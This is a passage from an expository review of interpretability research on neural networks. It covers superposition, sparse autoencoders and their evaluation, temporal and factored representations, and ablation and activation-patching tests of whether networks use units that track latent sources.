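Mixed selectivity is not by itself a sign of learning, though. *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex* simulated a reservoir, a recurrent network whose internal connections are random and fixed, and found mixed selectivity in 99.9% of its 1,000 units. *A geometric framework for understanding dynamic information integration in context-dependent computation* used a looser criterion that also counts linear mixing, and found that four types of mixed unit made up about 66% of its trained recurrent network.

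Units that detect combinations of sources help with some tasks more than others. An autoencoder only has to reproduce its input, so it doesn't need a unit that detects a combination of mouth shape and face outline. Covering every combination would also take many units, since ten binary sources have 1,024 combinations.

### More features than units

Research on language models usually calls the variables that a layer represents "features". A feature may be a latent source, or it may be something like the presence of a particular word. Most features are sparse, meaning that they are zero most of the time. A layer can exploit this to represent more features than it has units, which is called superposition. Elhage and colleagues, in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), demonstrated it in small networks. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) gives the simplest of these networks as

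$$h = Wx, \qquad y = \max(W^{\top}h + b,\ 0)$$

where x holds the features, h the activities of a smaller number of hidden units, and y the reconstruction. Each column of W is the direction that one feature has in the space of hidden activity.

Suppose there are three features and two hidden units. Three directions can't all be at right angles in a plane, but they can be 120 degrees apart:

$$w_1 = (1,\,0), \qquad w_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad w_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

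If features are either 0 or 1 and b is 0, the network gives these outputs:

| Active features | Hidden activity | Sums before negatives become 0 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

The network reconstructs a feature perfectly when no other feature is active, because the interference with the other two is negative and the output layer removes it. Errors occur only when two or more features are active at once. If each is active 5% of the time, independently of the others, this happens on only 0.7% of inputs, and the expected squared error is 0.004. A network that gave each of two features its own unit and guessed a constant for the third would have an error of 0.048. The triangle has the lower error whenever each feature is active less than a third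 of the time.

Trained networks do find such arrangements. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) notes that the columns of W can form regular polygons when the features are sparse enough. The hidden units in this model are linear, so rotating the triangle doesn't change the model's output, and the directions of the units are arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues also trained networks with a nonlinearity in the hidden layer. These networks had to compute the absolute values of 100 features with 40 hidden units. The nonlinearity could make features align with single units, but once the features were sparse enough, the network again represented more features than it had units.

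Superposition also limits linear decoding, at least as measured by R². In the triangle, the first unit has an r² of 0.67 with feature 1 and 0.17 with each of the others, and the second has an r² of 0.5 with each of features 2 and 3. The best linear decoder reaches an R² of only 0.67 for each feature, and the three values add up to 2, the number of units. In general, if the sources are independent, the R² values of linear decoding can't add up to more than the number of units. A decoder that also applies a threshold can do much better, as the output layer does here.

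### Looking for directions instead of units

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that researchers train on a layer's recorded activity to find the directions of its features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, write it as

$$f = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(a-b_{\text{dec}})+b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat a = W_{\text{dec}}f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here a is the layer's activity, â is its reconstruction, and f contains the activities of the SAE's units, which usually far outnumber the layer's. The function σ sets most of these activities to 0. Some SAEs do this by adding a penalty on activity, while TopK SAEs keep only the k most active units for each input. BatchTopK SAEs keep an average of k units per input across a batch, so some inputs can use more units than others. Each column of W_dec is the direction that one SAE unit adds to the reconstruction, and researchers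 hope that these directions match the features. For the triangle, three SAE units with directions w₁, w₂ and w₃ would match the features exactly.

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so researchers test SAEs on synthetic activity with known ones. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso generated activity in 768 dimensions from 16,384 features, of which 34 were active on average. Some features tended to occur together, and some could occur only when a more general one did. They scored recovery in two ways:

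- MCC here uses the cosine similarity between SAE directions and true directions, where 1 means identical, in place of the correlation between units and sources.
- F1 tests whether an SAE unit is active when its best-matching feature is. It combines the share of activations that are correct with the share of the feature's occurrences that the unit detects, and 1 is perfect.

The best SAEs reached an F1 of about 0.88. Supervised decoders, which learned from the true feature values, averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features. The SAEs that reconstructed the activity best were among the worst at recovering the features.

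*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results in a more crowded space, with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions and 20 active on average. When all features were equally frequent, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them, but a BatchTopK SAE recovered only 3 of the 3,200, where recovery means a cosine similarity above 0.8. When some features were much rarer, the TopK SAE recovered 43% and the other three types 7–9%, almost all of them the most frequent features. All four still explained about 71% of the variance.

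The two studies also use different scores. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso average F1 over the SAE's 4,096 units, so features that no unit tracks don't lower the score, while Korznikov and colleagues report the share of all true features that the SAE found. Both kinds of score are unreliable when the true directions are similar to each other, because one learned direction can then resemble several of them (*Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, 2026).

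Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on real language models with some of the SAEs' weights fixed at, or kept close to, random values. These SAEs scored 0.87 on interpretability and 0.73 on editing the model's behaviour, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained SAEs. A convincing description of an SAE unit is therefore weak evidence that the model itself uses that unit's direction.

### Adding time to sparse autoencoders

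A standard SAE processes each token (a word or part of a word) separately, so its training loss doesn't depend on the order of the tokens. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) proves that this amounts to assuming that features are independent from one token to the next. But in the language models studied, the preceding 500 tokens explained up to 80% of the variance in activity at the current token.

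Their alternative predicts part of the current activity from earlier tokens and applies an ordinary SAE to the rest. To compare the codes, they split the activity into slow and fast fluctuations with equal energy and measured each code's similarity to both, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Code | Slow part | Fast part |
|---|---|---|
| Standard SAEs | 0.35–0.37 | 0.54 |
| Predicted from earlier tokens | 0.75 | 0.18 |
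| The rest | 0.19 | 0.75 |

Standard SAEs thus favour the fast part. But the predicted code is a weighted average over earlier tokens, and averaging slows almost any signal, so some of the code's similarity to the slow part comes from the method's design.

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) reward slowness directly in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*. They train 20% of the SAE's units to have similar activity on neighbouring tokens and different activity on tokens from other texts. The second requirement stops the units from staying constant. In Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, these units changed less from token to token than the other 80% (0.10 compared with 0.15 on their measure), and reconstruction was only slightly worse. Decoders recovered the subject of exam questions better from this SAE than from standard ones. In a smaller model, replacing the contrast with other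 texts with a penalty on squared changes lowered decoding accuracy by 0.07 for the subject and by 0.10 for identifying the question a token came from.

This design fixes in advance which units should be slow, whereas *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) learns this during training. Each SAE unit has a state that follows the leaky-unit equation, with its own learned memory coefficient, and the SAE reconstructs the layer's activity from these states. Most units learned short memories and a few learned long ones. Memory is useful because each token can activate only about 20 units, and a state carried over from earlier tokens adds information without counting toward that limit.

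To test what the slow units track, Luo and colleagues joined exam questions from different subjects into one text and trained a linear decoder to identify the current subject, which is close to a known slow source. Decoding from the units with the longest memories worked nearly as well as decoding from units chosen using the subject labels, and much better than decoding from randomly chosen units. However, the random units mostly had short memories, and a longer memory alone helps a unit track a slow source. A fairer comparison would give random units the same memory coefficients as the slow ones.

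A feature can also describe a long passage without staying active throughout it. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) observes that conceptual features often appear at scattered positions, so it trains SAEs on activity averaged over a whole span of text. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, did something similar with chunks of 32 to 512 tokens. In a random sample of 1,000 units from their SAE, 34.8% responded to a consistent concept that surface cues such as a fixed phrase couldn't explain, compared with 17.2% for a standard SAE. Averaging helps to find such concepts, but it discards information about where in the chunk each one occurred.

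### Separate subspaces for separate sources

A network can represent its sources separately without giving each one a unit or even a single direction. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested this with five independent hidden processes. At each step, every process emitted a symbol, and the five symbols together determined one of 432 tokens. A transformer learned to predict the next token. It received only the token's number, which did not reveal that there were five processes.

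An ideal predictor must track the probability of each hidden state, given the tokens so far. Each of the five processes has three states whose probabilities add up to 1, so tracking one process takes two numbers. A factored code stores each process separately and needs 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions. A joint code stores a probability for every combination of states except one, which takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions. When the processes are independent, the factored code holds the same information as the joint code, because the probability of a combination is the product of the separate probabilities.

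The transformer learned the factored code. At the start of training, it took about 100 dimensions to explain 95% of the variance in its activity, and by the end it took 11. To find which dimensions each process used, Shai and colleagues varied the symbols of one process while holding the others fixed. The five sets of dimensions totaled 14 when counted separately and 12 when combined, so they overlapped only slightly. The network had 120 dimensions, too few for the full joint code, but one with 480 gave similar results. Simple recurrent networks and LSTMs also came closer to the factored code than to the joint one, though less clearly at larger sizes.

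Another test replaced some tokens with random ones, which made the factored code slightly inaccurate. Networks still compressed their activity to about 10 dimensions early in training. With a lot of noise, they later used more dimensions, which improved their predictions. Networks seem somewhat biased toward separating sources, beyond what accuracy requires.

This is good evidence for un-mixing at the level of subspaces. Each process occupied a plane, but the analysis doesn't require these planes to line up with the network's units. Single-unit correlations could therefore show blending everywhere in this network, even though the sources hardly overlap. SAEs might also fail to recover the planes cleanly, since each SAE feature has a single direction.

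### The case for single units

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that researchers gave up on single units too early. Units are already part of the network, so using them requires no extra training and leaves no reconstruction error. They compared units with SAE features in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, on sentences where the verb must agree with a singular or plural subject. They looked for the smallest set of units, and the smallest set of SAE features, that preserved the model's preference for the right verb when the rest were held at their average activity.

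About 200 units were enough for a nearly perfect result, as few as with SAE features. Earlier comparisons had made units look worse partly because they used the outputs of a layer's feedforward block, where the activities of its hidden units are already mixed. Using the hidden units themselves made the sets about 100 times smaller. This fits the toy models, in which applying a nonlinearity to each unit separately encourages features to align with units. The block's outputs have no such nonlinearity, and neither do the activities that Shai and colleagues analysed.

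Some single units had a clear role. On 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", changing the activity of one unit was enough to switch the model's answer from the capital to the state in most cases. In the grammatical result, though, the model needed about 200 units to carry one binary variable, whether the subject is singular or plural, from the subject to the verb. Each of those units may be worth examining, but a search for a single unit that tracks number would miss most of how the model handles it.

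## Does the network use the unit that tracks a source?

A unit's correlation with a source doesn't show whether the network uses the unit, because it depends only on the unit's activity and not on what later layers do with it. The first section described a unit that copied its source perfectly but had an output weight of 0. A network can also use a unit that is uncorrelated with the source. In the previous section, a decoder subtracted such a unit from another to cancel a fluctuation unrelated to the source. If an output layer relies on the same subtraction and the fluctuation varies as much as the source, removing the uncorrelated unit makes the error as large as if the output were constant.

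To find out what a network uses, researchers change a unit's activity while the network runs and measure what happens to the output.

### Three ways to disturb a unit

With the trained weights fixed, the researcher runs the network on some test inputs, then runs it again on the same inputs while replacing the unit's activity at every step. The replacement can be 0 (zero ablation), the unit's average activity (mean ablation) or its activity on a different input (a swap, often called activation patching).

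These replacements measure different things. Take a unit with activity 1 + s, where s is uniform between −1 and 1, and an output layer that subtracts 1 to recover s:

| Replacement for the unit's activity | Output | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| None | s | 0 |
| 0 | −1 | 1.33 |
| Its average, 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Its value on an unrelated input, 1 + s′ | s′ | 0.67 |

Three quarters of the error from zero ablation comes from removing the unit's mean activation, which has nothing to do with tracking. Mean ablation removes only the variation around that mean. Swapping in the unit's activation from another input supplies wrong information instead of none, so the error is twice that of mean ablation. But a swap also allows a more specific prediction, that the output should move to the source's value in the other input.

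*On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) found that setting units to their average output (mean ablation) did more damage than setting them to 0 in networks that classify small photographs. This is likely because these units output 0 whenever their total input is negative, so later layers often receive a 0 but may rarely receive the average. For groups of neurons in language models, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) finds that the two methods give similar results, although the damage from mean ablation is somewhat more specific to the task.

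A one-step disturbance would make slow units look more important than fast ones simply because slow units retain it longer. If a disturbance of size 1 enters the memory of a leaky unit with α = 0.6, 0.6 remains at the next step and 0.36 at the one after, for a total of 2.5 over all steps. In a memoryless unit the total is 1. Holding the replacement for the whole run avoids this bias.

Swaps, by contrast, hardly disturb a unit that tracks the face outline if the replacement comes from the next frame of the same video, because the outline is unchanged four times out of five. The replacement should come from a separately drawn sequence.

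### When removing one unit changes nothing

Suppose k units carry identical copies of a source and the output layer averages them. Setting one copy to its mean produces only 1/k² of the error from setting all of them to their means. With ten copies, that is 1%, so a researcher who tested units one at a time might conclude that the network uses none of them.

In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) found a case like this in Llama 3.1 8B. Six neurons in six layers help the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". Setting all six to 0 changed the model's predictions on prompts ending in "an" by a median KL divergence of 4.99, where 0 means no change and larger values mean more change. Setting six random neurons to 0 had almost no effect.

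They then zeroed nearly all the other neurons in those six layers and removed the six neurons in every combination. With all six present, the average divergence was 0.06. Removing any single one left it between 0.06 and 0.07, but removing all six raised it to 4.56. In another group, which copies names from earlier in the text, removing one particular neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. We can't tell which of these situations a unit is in from its correlation with a source.

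Such small groups also provide only a partial explanation. Groups of up to 128 neurons passed the tests in at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts, compared with 3% for a random baseline.

Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, is more pessimistic about single units. In a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, the median effect of removing one neuron was about a quarter of the smallest effect the method could reliably measure. Rankings of single neurons from two halves of the data correlated at only 0.06, while rankings of groups of 100 neurons correlated at 0.78. Mishra also reports that neurons' effects cancel, based on the finding that removing a group usually increased the loss even though its members' separate effects added up to a decrease. The evidence for cancellation is weaker, since a small systematic rounding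 error in each unmeasurably small effect could produce the same sum.

The two studies are compatible, because Mishra averaged the loss over whole passages of reasoning. A neuron whose removal adds 5 to the loss on one token in 100,000 adds 0.00005 on average, half the smallest change Mishra could measure. Shilov and colleagues would easily find that neuron if they tested it on prompts where removing it raises the loss.

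### Activity the network never produces

Disturbing a network may put it in a state that no real input causes. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that swapping single coordinates between natural states eventually produces unnatural ones, unless the natural states fill a box whose sides are parallel to the axes.

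In the aligned code, two sources that range independently between −1 and 1 fill such a box, so every swap gives a possible state. In the 45-degree blend, the box is rotated onto one corner. The states (1.41, 0) and (0, 1.41) both occur, but copying the second coordinate of the latter into the former gives (1.41, 1.41), which corresponds to a first source of 2, twice its maximum. Even in the aligned code, a swap can create an impossible state if the sources never take certain combinations of values, such as a wide-open mouth on a head turned fully away.

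Grant and colleagues call such states harmless if the difference doesn't affect what later layers compute. An unnatural state is worrying if it activates a pathway that real inputs never use and that pathway happens to produce the expected answer.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how easily this happens by planting pathways in language models that stayed silent on every test prompt. They then searched for the direction in a layer's activity that best changes the answer when swapped. On a task about gendered pronouns, 81–100% of the search's successes depended mainly on the planted pathways when these were of the kinds that pushed individual units out of their normal range. Common measures of how far the changed activity lay from natural activity did not reliably identify these cases.

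In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, by contrast, at most 0.8% of successful swaps relied on later units leaving their normal range. The figure was about 30% for one task in Qwen2.5-7B, but only when Liu and Chen excluded the direction that carried the information from the search. Swapping a single unit chosen in advance involves no such search, so I worry less about it than about swapping along an optimised direction.

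### Selective units in image classifiers

An early test of whether selective units matter came from Morcos and colleagues. Their selectivity index compares a unit's average activity for its preferred class, μ_max, with its average for all other classes, μ_rest:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

One study set units to 0 one at a time and measured the increase in test loss. The rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and this increase was 0.095 in a network that classified handwritten digits and −0.428 in one that classified small photographs, where the negative relationship was mostly in the early layers. By this measure, selective units were no more important than others.

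But the measure is biased against selective units because it pools all the classes. With 1,000 equally common classes, removing a unit that is essential for just one can lower overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. Removing a unit that helps a little with every class could easily lower it more. Pooling can also hide gains and losses that cancel out. *Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) describes a 2018 study by Zhou and colleagues in which removing selective units reduced accuracy on some classes and increased it on others, often leaving overall accuracy unchanged. The classes that lost accuracy were not always the ones the units responded to most strongly.

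Leavitt and Morcos added a term to the training loss that pushed selectivity down or up, rather than ablating units. In a network trained on Tiny ImageNet, reducing average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised test accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. In another network, they could reduce selectivity about twentyfold while losing roughly 2% in accuracy. Increasing selectivity made every network perform worse. They also checked that the networks had not moved the same selectivity into combinations of units.

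This shows that such networks don't need to learn very selective units. An ordinary network may still use the selective units it has, since a network trained under a different penalty may solve the task differently. Timing may also matter, as *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) finds that selectivity is important in the first rounds of training. None of these results directly concerns latent sources, because image classes are labels that the network learns to output.

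### Two units that carry number

In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) found two units for which tracking and use coincided. They set each of an LSTM's 1,300 hidden units to 0 in turn and tested whether the model still preferred the right verb form in sentences such as "the boy near the cars greets". Two units stood out, one for plural subjects and one for singular ones:

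| Subject | Noun in between | Intact network | Without plural unit | Without singular unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | Plural | 87.2% | Drop under 10 points | 54.2% |
| Plural | Singular | 92.0% | 48.0% | Drop under 10 points |
| Plural | Plural | 99.0% | 78.3% | Drop under 10 points |

Guessing would give 50%. Each unit also tracked the subject's number, since a decoder could still read it from the unit after the second noun. From the rest of the network, the decoder then read the number of the latest noun instead. The output weights were also consistent with this, with opposite signs for singular and plural verbs.

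Even so, removing either unit had little effect on easy sentences such as "the boy greets the guy", because other units carry number over short distances. When Lakretz and colleagues removed ten of those other units together, accuracy on the easy sentences fell significantly more than it did for 1,000 random groups of ten. Removing the singular unit also had no comparable effect on a mixed set of natural sentences. They might have missed the unit's effect if they had tested only easy or mixed sentences.

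Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, studied the same behaviour in Pythia-1B, a transformer. They measured the gap G between the log probabilities of the two verb forms, and defined two scores for a group of components C:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{G_{\text{intact}}-G_{C\to\text{mean}}}{G_{\text{intact}}}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{G_{\text{intact}}-G_{C\to\text{swap}}}{G_{\text{intact}}-G_{\text{other}}}$$

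The swap takes its values from a sentence that differs only in the subject's number, and G_other is the gap for that sentence. Mean ablation of 18 neurons and one attention head reduced the gap from 3.48 to 0.76, so necessity is 78%. The swap changed the gap to −2.29, compared with −3.48 for a complete reversal, so sufficiency is 83%. The head alone scored 67% for necessity and 68% for sufficiency, so it accounts for much of the effect. Some of the 18 neurons pushed the output towards the wrong verb form, which shows that a network can use a unit that responds to a source even when that unit makes the answer worse.

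These scores also apply to only one point in training. Pythia-1B had learned agreement by step 2,000 of 143,000, but the group of neurons responsible for it later shrank, and a different attention head replaced the earlier one.

Yao and colleagues first looked for components that affect the output and then examined what they respond to. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, used the reverse order, which is closer to the question here. They picked the units that responded most to each of 67 grammatical phenomena in seven language models, and found that the models' grammatical performance depended on them. So units that track a source in current models can also be units the network uses, but the evidence is mostly about groups of units, like the about 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues needed for subject–verb agreement.

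### Silencing fast and slow units

*Slow and Fast Neurons Cooperate in Contextual Working Memory through Timescale Diversity* reports the most direct test involving timescales, with a less obvious result. Tomoki Kurikawa trained recurrent networks with 200 hidden units, 160 with a time constant of 1 and 40 with a time constant of 10. Each trial began with a context cue, followed by two sensory cues. If the sensory cues matched, the network had to activate output 1 in the first context and output 2 in the second, so it had to remember the context throughout the trial.

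Fast units encoded the context more strongly, with an average score of about 0.8 compared with 0.5 for slow units. But in every network, Kurikawa raised the error more by setting ten randomly chosen slow units to 0 than by setting ten randomly chosen fast units to 0.

Silencing ten units removes a quarter of the slow group but only a sixteenth of the fast group. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a typical slow unit matters more than a typical fast one, but not that the slow group as a whole matters more. The fast group may have had more spare units to compensate for the loss. Silencing 40 fast units would match the fraction silenced in the slow group, and silencing all 40 slow units would allow a comparison between the whole slow group and an equal number of fast units.

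The encoding score is not a correlation either. For each unit, it is the largest difference at any moment between the average activity in the two contexts:

$$D = \max_t \left|\,\bar h_{\text{context 1}}(t)-\bar h_{\text{context 2}}(t)\,\right|$$

Halving a unit's activity halves D but leaves its correlation with the context unchanged. D also doesn't measure how long a difference lasts, so a unit that differs by 0.8 for an instant gets a higher D than one that differs by 0.5 for the whole trial, although only the second still holds the context when the answer is due. Slow units are also at a disadvantage. If a cue pushes a fast unit and a slow unit from 0 towards 1 for seven units of time, the fast one nearly reaches 1 and the slow one reaches 0.50.

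The slow units may have tracked the context better than the fast ones by a measure that covers the whole trial, so the result isn't really a case of units that track a source weakly but matter a lot. The task error also doesn't show what the network lost, because losing either the context or the first sensory cue produces wrong answers. Swapping the slow units' values between trials could distinguish these two losses. If the slow units carry the context, giving them their values from a trial with the same sensory cues but the other context should switch the network's answer to the other output.

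### Errors for one source and not the others

Some studies of language models use this kind of selective test. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) examines neurons in GPT-2 that respond to one meaning of an ambiguous word such as "match". Removing them raised perplexity by 0.55 on sentences with that meaning and lowered it by 0.10 on sentences with the other. Removing the same number of neurons that did not distinguish the meanings lowered perplexity by 0.07 on the first set of sentences and raised it by 0.17 on the second.

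Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, did this on a much larger scale, with 46 tasks and six models. For each task, they found the 0.1% of neurons with the largest estimated effect, replaced their activity with values from altered versions of the problems, and measured accuracy on all the other tasks:

| Neurons important for | Accuracy lost on tasks of the same kind | Accuracy lost on other kinds |
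|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 points | under 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 points | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 points | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 points | 2.0 |

These are broad skills and large groups of neurons, not sources and single units, but the same design would work for a network with fast and slow sources:

1. Train a network to reproduce several independent sources, and match units to sources on one run.
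2. On a new run, measure the error for each source separately.
3. Hold one unit at its average for the whole run and measure the errors again. Divide each increase by the source's variance, so that the sources are comparable.
4. Swap in the unit's values from a run where only its matched source is different, and check which outputs change.
5. Repeat for every unit and for several training seeds.

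For two independent sources with variance 1, the arithmetic gives clearly different patterns. Here, unit 1 is the disturbed unit and the swap changes only source 1:

| Network | Error increase with unit 1 at its average (source 1, source 2) | Share of the swapped change that reaches each output |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned code | 1, 0 | all, none |
| 45-degree blend | 0.5, 0.5 | half, half |
| Aligned, with two averaged copies of unit 1 | 0.25, 0 | half, none |
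| Unit 1 follows source 1, but its output weight is 0 | 0, 0 | none, none |

When there are many copies, the third pattern is hard to distinguish from the fourth. Tests in a large layer therefore have to disturb progressively larger groups of units, starting with those most selective for the source. Each comparison group should have the same number of units, chosen at random from those in the same layer with similar memory coefficients and similar variation in activity. Otherwise, disturbing the selective units might do more damage just because they are slow or very active. Chien and colleagues compared their controllers and integrators with random groups of equal size, but didn't match the units' timescales.

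The autoencoders of Rahimi Moghaddam and colleagues would be easy to test first, since they have only three hidden units. The test should compare the outputs with the clean states, because a unit that passes on noise can lower the error measured against the noisy inputs. If the network uses its long-memory unit for the slow source, holding that unit at its average should raise the error for the slow row. The error for the fast row should stay about the same, or fall if the long-memory unit was only adding error there.
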